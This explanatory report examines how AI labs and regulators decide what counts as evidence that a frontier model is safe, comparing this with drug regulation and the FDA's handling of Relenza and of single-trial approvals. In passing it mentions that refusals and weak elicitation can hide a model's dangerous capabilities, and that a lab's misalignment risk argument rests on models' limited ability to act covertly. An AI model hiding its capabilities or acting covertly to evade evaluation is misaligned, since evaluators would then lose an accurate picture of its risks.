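# How AI labs and regulators negotiate what counts as evidence of safety

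## What does it take to support a claim that an AI model is safe?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that train these models, called labs, publish a document with each major release describing how they tested the model and what they concluded. Some of these conclusions are safety claims, or statements that the model's risks are absent, low or adequately controlled. Governments, customers and the public have to decide how much to trust these claims, and few can run the tests themselves.

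Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, distinguish the descriptive statement that a model achieved a certain score on a test from the normative statement that the model is safe enough. To conclude from the score that the model is safe enough, somebody has to apply an evidentiary standard, which is a written or tacit rule about what evidence that conclusion needs.

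One example of a safety claim is that a model gives no significant help in making a biological weapon. An evidentiary standard for this claim has to specify who must prove it, what kind of evidence they need and how much, who produces the evidence, and who judges it. Sociologists of regulatory science, the science that agencies use to make decisions, have long asked much the same questions about drugs and pesticides.

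### How labs test for danger

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In biology, it may be a set of questions about laboratory problems, a long task the model works through with software tools, or an exercise in which specialists plan an attack with the model's help and grade how much the model contributed. A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search.

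Test scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a test about them, and a reader could mistake its refusals for ignorance. For this reason, the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 relied partly on an earlier version without the safeguards, though even that version sometimes refused. Testers can also give a model better prompts, search tools, more computing time or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, which benefits a lab that wants to launch a product. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice therefore calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what likely attackers could manage.

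A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the lab promises stronger protections. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a lab publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports that cover all its models at once.

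### Five questions inside one claim

Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon of this kind. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but judges that it falls short of CB-2.

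When the evidence is unclear, the side with the burden of proof loses. Anthropic puts that burden on itself for the CB-1 threshold. It finds it difficult to say with full confidence that Mythos 5.1 passes the threshold, but applies the safeguards anyway. This practice began with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. OpenAI also applied safeguards to ChatGPT agent that July, while admitting that it had no definitive evidence of the danger.

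On CB-2, by contrast, Anthropic placed a model below the threshold despite its doubts. In June 2026 it called its judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The doubt did lead it to restrict access to some kinds of biology research. Requiring the lab to show that a model is safe protects the people a dangerous model would harm, though the safeguards also block some biologists' legitimate questions. The lab benefits if critics must instead show that the model is dangerous, because they cannot freely examine it.

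The kind of evidence matters just as much. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On two longer virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Specialists who worked with the model were less impressed, though these scores alone would suggest that it outclasses most virologists. Biologists gave its help a median of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search.

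Anthropic's case on CB-2 relies on experts' reports that the model offered few novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that take expertise to catch. Relying on these reports over quiz scores seems reasonable, since a quiz bears little resemblance to the work of a weapons programme. But the reports are also more favourable to the lab than the quiz scores, and an outsider can rerun a quiz far more easily than a panel of experts.

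The format of a test can change whether a model appears to have improved. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked at how OpenAI had tested its o3 model on an early variant of SecureBio's virology test. With one correct option per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio later asked both models to pick out every correct option, and on that harder version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to mislead, since it had stated which format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But a reader of the model card would still have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 on the test.

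AI labs' safety frameworks mostly use adjectives to define how much help from a model is too much. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes them side by side. Anthropic's threshold concerns the ability to "significantly help", and OpenAI's concerns "meaningful" assistance to novices relative to the tools available in 2021. That fixed baseline prevents OpenAI from calling a new model's extra help small just because its rivals' models, or its own last one, already gave as much. If the comparison were with today's tools, each release could look harmless next to the one before.

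There are fewer numerical cutoffs for the more serious threshold, CB-2. In November 2026 the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the next system card and agreed that the new model had not crossed CB-2, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it. In one exercise in the card, no team's plan had ever earned more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If nobody decides beforehand whether a 5 or an 8 would be enough, the lab keeps its discretion. A fixed number can also fail if the test behind it measures the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it increasingly doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work.

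Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, while outside organisations designed some of the biology tests and ran others. In-house testing has advantages because the lab knows its model best and already has the version without safeguards, but the lab also has a launch date to meet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) warns that labs write their reports on aggressive commercial schedules. It notes that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. The paper does not accuse any AI lab of doing the same, but uses these cases to show that other industries have produced misleading safety evidence when outsiders could not look closely. Independent testers reduce this worry, though those who need the lab's permission to see the model have an incentive to stay on good terms with it.

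Finally, someone has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided what they showed, which gives the lab the benefit of every close call. Having a regulator judge instead would shift power towards the state, although the regulator would still depend on the lab for much of what it knew. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to demand reproducible evidence from papers that make safety claims, with sensitive material going to a confidential panel of unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes. The proposal has merit, but it would give the decision to people much like those who proposed it.

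### Four kinds of claim, and what it takes to check them

"This model is safe" can mean several things, and labs have been moving from one meaning to another as their models improve. The simplest meaning is that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Few labs would now claim this about biology without qualification. Anthropic came close in June 2026 with Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, when it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model's help to would-be weapon makers was "limited". A lab can instead claim that a model has not crossed a threshold, but such a model can still have considerable dangerous ability, as Mythos 5 showed.

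Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the lab can no longer base its case for release on what the model is unable to do, and has to argue that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra in September as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. Safeguards also change after launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85% to spare harmless users, while still blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been sensible, but tests of the old filter are no longer direct evidence about the new one.

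The broadest claim is that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this kind of argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The argument has eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, including that the models have limited ability to act covertly and that the lab's own list of threats is sufficient. A reader who rejects one of them has to work out how much of the conclusion is still supported.

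McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM reporting checklist, drawn up with 23 experts, and Vishwarupe and colleagues' inventory show roughly what an outsider would need in each case.

| Claim | Example | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Capability absent | The model cannot help to design a pathogen | Test questions, scoring rules, the exact version tested, details of elicitation, human scores for comparison |
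| Threshold not crossed | Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 | The same, plus the reasons for the threshold and the result that would have crossed it |
| Safeguard adequate | Filters stop attackers from using a model's hacking skills | The attacks that testers tried, how many succeeded, who the testers were, the version of the filter now in use |
| Remaining risk acceptable | Catastrophic risk from misalignment is low | The whole argument, its assumptions, the evidence for each step, the level of risk the lab will tolerate |

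Outsiders rarely get all this information. Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. None of the cards included a sample question from its chemical and biological benchmarks, full details of elicitation, or the findings that would have proved its conclusions wrong. The researchers had picked labs that were already ahead on disclosure, so the average lab presumably disclosed less. Disclosure practices have changed since then, and the Mythos 5.1 card includes the experts' scoring scale and the scores considered notable for CB-1.

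Vishwarupe and colleagues go further and describe an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the greatest consequences are the hardest to reproduce. An ordinary machine-learning result often comes with code and a fixed set of test questions, while a lab's conclusion about society-wide risk may come with no traceable method. Their work is a position paper, and its grades for each type of claim are broad judgements, but the item-by-item check by Reed and colleagues supports the same conclusion for biology.

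Labs have a good reason to keep some evidence secret, since a detailed test of bioweapons knowledge could help someone who wants to build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a lab show such material to an independent body, which then vouches for it in the published report. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that if nobody outside the lab can see the evidence, even in confidence, the lab must narrow its claim to what it can show.

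### The parties, and the move from promises to law

A handful of organisations recur in these disputes.

- The labs, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the models, write the frameworks and run most of the tests.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models and publishes some of its findings.
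- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within the Department of Commerce, evaluates models for the American government.
- California regulates large developers through a 2025 statute, SB 53, and its Office of Emergency Services receives their incident reports.
- Outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio test models or review a lab's evidence, usually on terms they have agreed with the lab.

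The labs' obligations began as voluntary commitments. In 2023 leading companies promised the White House that they would, among other things, test for dangerous capabilities. The first frontier safety framework appeared that September, and OpenAI published its own in December. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve that had published one. In Europe, binding duties took effect on 2 August 2025 under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool written by independent experts. California's SB 53 followed in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*,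 2026). The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, a year after the European duties took effect, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports.

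## How do sociologists explain what regulators accept as evidence?

Regulators usually justify a decision by pointing to the data and the public interest. On this account, an agency that approves a poor drug has simply misjudged what the public needed. Sociologists who study regulation agree that data matter but doubt that data alone determine the decision. European regulators, for example, let the maker of the influenza drug Relenza claim a larger benefit than American regulators would allow, according to Mulinari and Davis's *The will of Congress?* (2020).

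Some sociologists start with the work, because scientists who serve a regulator have to produce an answer by a deadline and defend it in court. Others start with power, and ask which companies, politicians and patients could do an agency the most harm if it upset them.

### Science made for a decision

Sheila Jasanoff made "regulatory science" a standard term with her 1990 book *The Fifth Branch*. She wanted to contrast this kind of science with ordinary research, according to Making Science Public's *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science* (2014).

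An agency's scientists have to answer the questions required by law, when the law requires it, while researchers aim to learn something new and can leave a question open for as long as it takes. According to the reflection paper *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?*, assessors at the European Food Safety Authority must deliver a result within a set time and describe its uncertainties in a form that officials can use.

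Regulatory scientists also answer to more people than researchers do, who mostly have to satisfy other researchers. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to defend its science to Congress, the courts, the White House and its own advisers. People interviewed for *Exploring experiences of the regulatory toxicology system* listed avoiding legal or scientific challenges among regulators' goals, and described the goal of academics as research and discovery.

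The law may require less certainty than a researcher would want. In the 1970s Congress told the EPA to act before harm occurred, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that agencies "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties". Jasanoff uses the term "serviceable truth" for an answer that is good enough to act on.

Her main point is that regulatory results do not get the testing that research results get when other scientists build on them. A regulatory result leads instead to a decision, such as a ban on a pesticide. Its credibility therefore depends on how the agency arrived at it, and opponents attack the procedure.

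The EPA had to act on chemicals suspected of causing cancer before anyone had proof of harm in humans, so it inferred the risk to humans from animal tests, using a series of assumptions. In 1972 it wrote down seven principles for making this inference, to justify cancelling the registration of the pesticide DDT. It had seventeen by 1975, when it took up the pesticides heptachlor and chlordane, and by 1985 a White House science office had listed thirty-one. Some of the growth may reflect advances in cancer research, but Jasanoff attributes much of it to litigation. Spelling out the assumptions also gave critics more to dispute. If she is right, a standard under legal attack will become longer and more procedural without settling the dispute.

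Liora Salter's related term "mandated science", from her 1988 book of that name, means science that people produce or interpret for public policy. Salter was especially interested in expert committees. These review the literature as researchers do, but Grundmann's *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies* (2017) stresses that their purpose is to reach a recommendation, not to discover anything. One scientist told Salter that such work was "not science, but 'screening'". Ed Levy, who worked with Salter, gave the example of a committee that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on skin and eye drugs. Each member votes on whether a drug is safe and effective overall, a question wider than any member's own discipline.

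Salter also observed that governments want clear answers that science often cannot give. A committee asked for such answers will be tempted to sound more certain than its members are.

### Drawing the line between science and policy

Scientists should answer scientific questions, and elected officials or their appointees should answer political ones, so the parties to a dispute have a reason to argue about which kind of question it is. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this kind of argument "boundary work" in a 1983 paper on how scientists present themselves to the public. He found that scientists describe science as pure or applied, theoretical or empirical, depending on which description best supports their claim to authority or resources.

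Jasanoff's *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (1987) extends the idea to disputes over carcinogens, in which officials and interest groups draw such lines as eagerly as scientists do. Velsicol, which made the pesticides heptachlor and chlordane, wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the EPA's cancer principles. The EPA replied by stressing that the principles were policy, which gave it a reason to keep the academy out. It supported them by citing its own announcements instead of scientific journals. At the same time, in the hearings on whether Velsicol could keep selling the two pesticides, the agency asked the judge to accept the same principles as facts, which would have spared it from having to prove them.

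The EPA's opponents did the same. In 1991 the White House budget office, which thought the agency exaggerated risks, declared that applying animal results to people had no accepted scientific basis. Jasanoff reports a reasonable scientific consensus that chemicals which cause tumours in animals would also cause them in humans. But if the assumption was only a policy choice, the budget office had as good a claim as the EPA to make that choice. It had already tried to rewrite four of the agency's guidelines in 1986.

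In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council advised agencies to keep the assessment of a risk clearly distinct from decisions about what to do. But the same report conceded that assessors cannot avoid policy choices, such as how cautious to be when evidence is lacking, and it left both jobs with the same agencies.

Some of these disputes did end. In 1981 the EPA defended its decision not to regulate formaldehyde by holding a "science court", made up mostly of industry experts and its own staff, but the result persuaded few people. Later in the decade, new industry data on how rats absorb the chemical suggested that low doses were less dangerous than the EPA had assumed. This time the agency consulted its outside Science Advisory Board, which demanded better support for the EPA's cautious position. The EPA then convened a separate expert panel, which called the new data an "important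 first step" that needed further validation. The panel's judgment settled the matter in the EPA's favour for the time being.

Scientists and regulators meeting at the Banbury Center in New York concluded that dioxin must bind to a receptor in the body before it does any harm. This gave the EPA grounds to reconsider a risk model it had defended for years against European and Canadian practice.

Jasanoff argues that disputes over regulatory evidence end when the question is narrow and the people answering it have no visible stake. Disputes over broader questions, such as how cautious cancer guidelines should be in general, continued. Two successful reviews are a small sample, but they suggest that independent review helps most when the reviewers are free to disagree with the agency that consulted them.

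### Capture, corporate bias and reputation

Jasanoff explains why disputes over evidence are hard to settle, but says less about who tends to win them. Political accounts of regulation address that question. The best known is Marver Bernstein's life-cycle theory, which Abraham and Balendran (2025) summarise in *The Political Sociology of NICE*. A disaster, such as a drug that injures many people, leads the government to create an agency. At first the agency is zealous and keeps its distance from the industry. Over the years its staff consult with companies, hear from their lobbyists, and move between agency and company jobs. Eventually the agency serves the industry instead of the public, which political scientists call capture. Another disaster then starts the cycle again.

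In John Abraham's theory of corporate bias, industry has a privileged position from the beginning. Companies influence the agency both directly and through ministers, presidents and legislators, who may have their own reasons for wanting a strong national industry. A government can therefore loosen the rules on its own initiative, without anyone first wearing down the agency's resistance. Abraham later added that agencies become even less independent when they compete for companies' fees. The British medicines regulator has drawn over 80% of its funding from such fees.

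Pluralists disagree with both Bernstein and Abraham. They see the state as a referee between many interest groups, none of which dominates permanently.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA, argues that agencies guard their reputations because their power depends on what audiences such as scientists, doctors, patients, companies and Congress think of them. In 2004 he wrote that patients did more than drug companies to make delay politically damaging for the FDA, because they make its consequences visible. On this view, the evidence an agency demands will depend on which audience can do it the most damage. It will be stricter if it mainly fears losing scientists' respect, and quicker if it mainly fears television coverage of dying patients. Carpenter offered this partly as an alternative to the theory of regulatory capture, but the two can coincide. If an agency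 most fears a Congress friendly to industry, protecting its reputation may mean giving companies what they want.

### What the files on Relenza show

These theories often fit the same decision, so researchers need evidence of how officials reached it. Mulinari and Davis found an unusually full record for Relenza, which the FDA approved in July 1999 after its reviewers had criticised the evidence and its advisory committee had voted against approval. They read the reviews, the committee's transcript, and memos of the agency's calls and meetings with the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome.

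The company had run three main trials. The table gives the reduction in the median time until symptoms eased, compared with a placebo. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| Trial | All patients | Patients with confirmed influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.5 days (p < 0.001) | 2.5 days (p < 0.001) |
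| Southern Hemisphere | 1.5 days (p = 0.011) | 1.5 days (p = 0.004) |
| North America | 0.5 days (p = 0.228) | 1.0 day (p = 0.078) |

The North American trial was the largest, and the only one with American patients. Michael Elashoff, the FDA's statistical reviewer, judged it negative and saw an obvious explanation. North American patients had taken almost twice as much ordinary cold medicine as the Europeans, so perhaps Relenza added little to the relief that medicine already gave. On 24 February 1999 the committee voted 13 to 4 against recommending approval.

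The next day the head of the FDA's antiviral division told the company that the committee's role was only advisory. On 2 March Glaxo Wellcome complained in a long letter that the division's position was at odds with "the will of Congress" that drug approval should proceed swiftly, a reference to a 1997 law meant to speed up reviews. By 1 April officials were inviting the company to join them in "trying to construct an argument for approvability" and suggesting further analyses of the North American data. Searching a finished trial for effects in this way tends to produce false positives, yet the new analyses found no convincing effect.

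The division then began calling the trial "inconclusive" instead of negative. In July it offered a label stating that the North American studies "suggested up to one day" of benefit, and told the company this was the most generous statement it could justify. The FDA refused to include the range of 1 to 2.5 days that the company had wanted, and also declined to recommend the drug for patients at high risk of complications.

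Mulinari and Davis use these files to test several explanations for Relenza's approval. Officials spoke of a public health need, but they had low expectations of the drug and did not recommend it for the patients with the greatest need. The advisers had discussed the danger of a pandemic and still voted against approval. Patient groups had not campaigned for Relenza, so their pressure cannot explain the approval. A wish to let doctors and patients choose for themselves does not explain it either, because the vague label gave them little information on which to base a choice.

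That leaves capture, corporate bias and a version of the reputation account. Documents could separate the first two by showing where the push for leniency began. If the agency was captured, the push should have started inside it, among officials who had come to regard companies as clients. If the cause was corporate bias, it should have started higher up, in laws and political appointments that came before the agency's change of attitude.

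The FDA's record contains some of each. Republicans in Congress had spent years attacking the agency, some had proposed privatising drug review altogether, and the company's letter appealed to a law that came out of this campaign. This points to corporate bias, but the letter cannot be the whole cause. Officials were already discussing the wording of a label with the company before the committee voted, and the division head's reassurance came before the letter. This suggests a cooperative habit already existed, though the memos cannot show whether it grew from long contact with companies or from fear of Congress. Mulinari and Davis conclude that their evidence fits three explanations: corporate bias, a "cultural" form of capture, and the protection of the agency's standing with Congress. Their study is much more useful for ruling out other explanations than for choosing among these three.

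Relenza's reception in Britain separates these explanations more clearly. The British government set up NICE in February 1999 to decide which drugs are worth their cost to the health service. That October, NICE issued its first verdict against Relenza. As Abraham and Balendran recount, senior executives of three drug companies protested to the Prime Minister, and within a month the government had formed a task force with the industry, excluding patients' and doctors' groups. In November 2000, NICE reversed its decision.

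NICE was in its second year, so it had hardly had time to grow old in Bernstein's sense, and the companies had appealed to authorities above it. Both facts favour the theory of corporate bias. NICE's own explanation was that the manufacturer had submitted more data, though many medical experts in the health service doubted that the evidence had really changed. Abraham devised the theory, and Davis wrote a book with him that supports it, so it would be useful for scholars with no attachment to it to examine the same files.

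### Why regulators and companies talk to each other

Regulators can have reasons other than capture for meeting companies privately, according to the French sociologist Boris Hauray, who studied European medicines regulation. He conducted 70 interviews and observed the European agency's scientific committee in 2000. *Négociation et argumentation dans la relation de contrôle* (Hauray, 2005) gives three reasons why regulators accept these contacts. They want companies to know before a trial begins what evidence the agency will expect. They need information that only the company has, such as how a drug affected a particular group of patients. They also worry that rejecting a useful drug because the company tested it badly would harm the patients who need it, whereas an examiner who fails a badly prepared candidate harms no one else.

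Hauray divides these meetings into argumentation and negotiation. In argumentation, each side gives reasons the other has to take seriously. The company need not be sincere, but it has to present its case as valid scientific reasoning, and it knows that evaluators remember firms that have misled them. The committee also protects itself. Nearly 50 people from the agencies faced five or six from the company, who were not allowed to recite their experts' credentials.

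Sometimes the company's reasons persuaded the committee. Members had doubts about an ointment for skin lesions because it did nothing for some patients and seriously harmed others. After hearing from the company, they accepted that patients would stop using the ointment on their own because the harm was so visible, and they approved it for very limited uses.

When they negotiate, the agency and the company trade promises and threats. The agency can refuse approval, and the company can withdraw its application, which deprives patients of the drug for a while. They bargain over which patients the label will cover and what further studies the company will run after launch. When a company would not concede, the committee sometimes held a mock vote the day before the real one to show it was prepared to refuse approval.

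Hauray saw this fail with a drug he calls X, intended for a fatal disease whose only existing treatment damaged the kidneys. Committee members practically begged the company to propose a narrower group of patients. The company refused, apparently because its headquarters expected full approval, as it had won in the United States. The committee unanimously rejected the drug.

Hauray thinks both kinds of exchange can lead to better decisions, because a limited approval with further studies may serve patients better than a refusal. But he acknowledges the danger that companies know more about their products than the agency does, and have a stronger bargaining position when patients are demanding a drug or US regulators have already approved it.

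His distinction also applies to the FDA's review of Relenza. When the agency asked for further analyses, it was inviting an argument. The analyses failed, but the two sides then negotiated, and the agency approved the drug after the company agreed to caveats on the label.

### Is this just scientific disagreement?

A scientist might object that all these accounts treat ordinary disagreement as politics. Two of Relenza's three trials succeeded, and the FDA's own medical officer wrote that the decision "can be argued in either direction". A division head can weigh mixed evidence differently from 13 advisers without giving in to anyone. The theories are also flexible enough to fit opposite outcomes. When the FDA yielded to the company, Mulinari and Davis saw industry influence, and when it held firm, they credited its scientific culture. Jasanoff has even told an interviewer that no science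 is free of bias, since choosing an experiment already means choosing a path. If all science is biased, finding bias in a regulator's science explains very little.

Industry also makes a version of this objection. Henry and Conrad (2007), who worked for the American Chemistry Council, argue in *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities* that people should judge a study by its quality, regardless of why it was done. They would rely on peer review, disclosure of funding and formal rules of laboratory practice.

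Two sides can accept the same data and still disagree about whether it is enough evidence, because they disagree about which mistakes are worse, and better data will not settle that. *Methodological tensions in risk assessment and benefit assessment* (Todt and Luján, 2025) describes one such dispute, over health claims on food in the European Union. The European Food Safety Authority wants to protect shoppers from false claims, so in practice it expects randomised trials, which can show that a food causes the benefit. Because the benefits of food are often slight and slow to appear, this standard also rejects some true claims. Critics would accept weaker kinds of study, and with them some false claims, so that more people eat healthier food.

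Todt and Luján call their classification tentative because it covers only a few cases. They also cite evidence that even high-quality drug trials tend to favour the companies that fund them, which is a problem for Henry and Conrad's proposal.

Not every regulatory decision is political. Even Abraham, the sharpest critic of industry influence among these writers, has said that regulatory science is not "simply politics by another name". Choosing which mistake to risk is a legitimate part of a regulator's job. Suspicion is more reasonable when an agency changes its conclusion without new evidence, as the FDA did between February and July 1999.

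### What to look for in a new field

Where regulation is only beginning, as with frontier AI, each account leads one to expect something different.

| Account | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Public interest | Standards change after new findings about the risk, and become stricter or looser as the findings suggest |
| Regulatory science | Rules grow longer after each challenge, and disputes end only when a body that both sides trust answers a narrow question |
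| Boundary work | The same party calls a question scientific before one audience and political before another |
| Life cycle | A new agency starts out strict and softens over the years as its staff and the companies' staff mix |
| Corporate bias | Companies help to write the first rules while other groups have little access, and politicians relax the rules without waiting for the agency |
| Reputation | The standard moves when a different audience gains the power to embarrass the agency, even against the industry's wishes |
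| Negotiation | The agency lowers its demands in return for concessions, with no new data or arguments |

Several of these observations fit more than one explanation. If an agency becomes stricter after a disaster, it may have learned something about the risk, restarted Bernstein's cycle, or wanted to protect its reputation. Early leniency is more informative, because it counts against Bernstein's life cycle and is what Abraham would expect. The order of events matters most, and establishing it requires dated drafts, minutes and letters. Mulinari and Davis could reconstruct five months of talks because the FDA's memos were public. Where such records stay confidential, outsiders see only the final rule, which almost any of these accounts can explain.

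## How did drug regulators set their standard of proof, and how has it moved?

In the United States, a company must persuade the FDA that a new drug is safe and that it works before selling it. Some people would like to put the same burden of proof on sellers of AI models. Congress wrote the legal test of whether a drug works in 1962 and relaxed it in 1997. Much of the change since then has come from how the FDA applies the test.

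### From two trials to one

Congress passed the 1962 law after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The law required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. Herder's *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (2023) points out that the FDA had started asking for proof of effectiveness several years earlier, so the law partly codified what the agency already did.

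Substantial evidence means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. In these investigations, researchers typically compare patients who take the drug with a control group, assign patients to the groups at random, and keep both patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug. The definition doesn't specify a number of trials or a statistical cutoff. But because "investigations" is plural, the FDA took the definition to mean that a company should normally succeed in two pivotal trials, the main trials supporting its application.

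The 1997 law, which Glaxo Wellcome invoked when it pressed the FDA to approve Relenza, allowed the agency to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as a trial in a related disease or laboratory work on how the drug acts. According to *One and Done*, a guide for drug developers by the law firm Gibson Dunn, two trials remained the norm, and a company that wanted to run only one had to convince the FDA that a second was unnecessary or infeasible.

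Companies increasingly won approval for new drugs with a single pivotal trial. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of approvals with at least two pivotal trials fell from over 80% in 1995–97 to about 50% in 2015–17. In 2024, 66% of the new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre relied on one trial, according to figures in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study. These counts use different definitions, but all are consistent with a shift towards fewer trials.

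Some of the change reflects the kinds of drugs that companies now develop. Cancer drugs have become the largest group of new approvals, and a second trial can be hard to justify when the first has already shown that a drug saves lives. Messner (2008), in *Fast Track*, a history of the FDA's quicker approval routes, says that people often tacitly agree on a new practice before anyone writes it into a rule. One-trial approval seems to have spread this way, since by 2024 it was the usual practice but still officially the exception.

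### What the second trial adds

By convention, a trial succeeds if the drug does better than the control with a p-value below 0.05. Half of that 5% covers results in which the drug looks worse than the control, so a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing, or 1 in 40. If two independent trials must both succeed, its chance of passing falls to 1/40 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,600.

This assumes that the company runs exactly two trials. If it runs three and needs only two to succeed, the chance that a useless drug passes rises to about 1 in 540. The FDA approved Relenza on two successful trials out of three.

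The chance that an approved drug is useless also depends on how many of the tested drugs work, so none of these figures gives that chance on its own. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works.

| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Effective drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | One | 90 | 22 or 23 | 20% |
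| 100 of 1,000 | Two | 81 | Fewer than 1 | 0.7% |
| 500 of 1,000 | One | 450 | 12 or 13 | 2.7% |
| 500 of 1,000 | Two | 405 | Fewer than 1 | Under 0.1% |

If only one drug in ten works, the second trial keeps about 22 useless drugs and nine good ones off the market. If half of them work, it keeps out about 12 useless drugs and 45 good ones. Whether the second trial is worthwhile therefore depends on what share of the drugs work, and on how much worse it is to sell a useless drug than to withhold a good one.

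A single trial can protect against a chance result as well as two trials can if the FDA sets its threshold at 1 in 1,600 instead of 1 in 40. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, quotes Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, as saying that many of the large heart trials he worked on as an academic essentially met the two-trial criterion on their own. But a second trial with different doctors and patients also guards against mistakes peculiar to the first, which a lower p-value does not do.

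### One trial becomes the default

In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced that the agency would now normally expect one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, a standard that had previously been the exception. Martin Makary was the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. They published the announcement as an opinion article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, titled *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026).

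Prasad and Makary accept the arithmetic, which they give as 250 false successes in 10,000 for one trial and 6 in 10,000 for two. They argue that it matters most when companies test inert substances and have no other way to tell whether a drug does anything. Researchers now often know which molecule a drug acts on, and can check whether it reaches that molecule and changes the patient's biochemistry as expected. Prasad and Makary think today's drugs belong in the lower rows of the table. They may be right, but their article doesn't estimate how many drugs entering their final trials work.

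They also estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years, and they argue that cheaper development would weaken companies' case for high prices. They add that two badly designed trials can both mislead, for instance if the control group gets a treatment that doctors have abandoned, and that reviewers with only one trial to read could examine its design more closely. They are right that repeating a trial does not fix a bad design, but an agency could require two well-designed trials.

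The exceptions are broad. The FDA may still ask for more trials if nobody knows exactly how a drug works, if the trial has a weakness, or if it measured something short-lived, changeable or indirect.

Some specialists thought that little would change, since most new drugs already needed only one trial. One former industry executive told BioSpace that the policy was "more of a talking point." Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, thought that few extra drugs might be approved on one trial, but that the balance of power between the FDA and companies would shift. Companies used to have to argue that one trial was enough. They must still prove that their drugs work, but the FDA now has to justify asking for more evidence. Prasad and Makary expected the new default to matter for much the same reason, and cited research showing that defaults anchor people's decisions.

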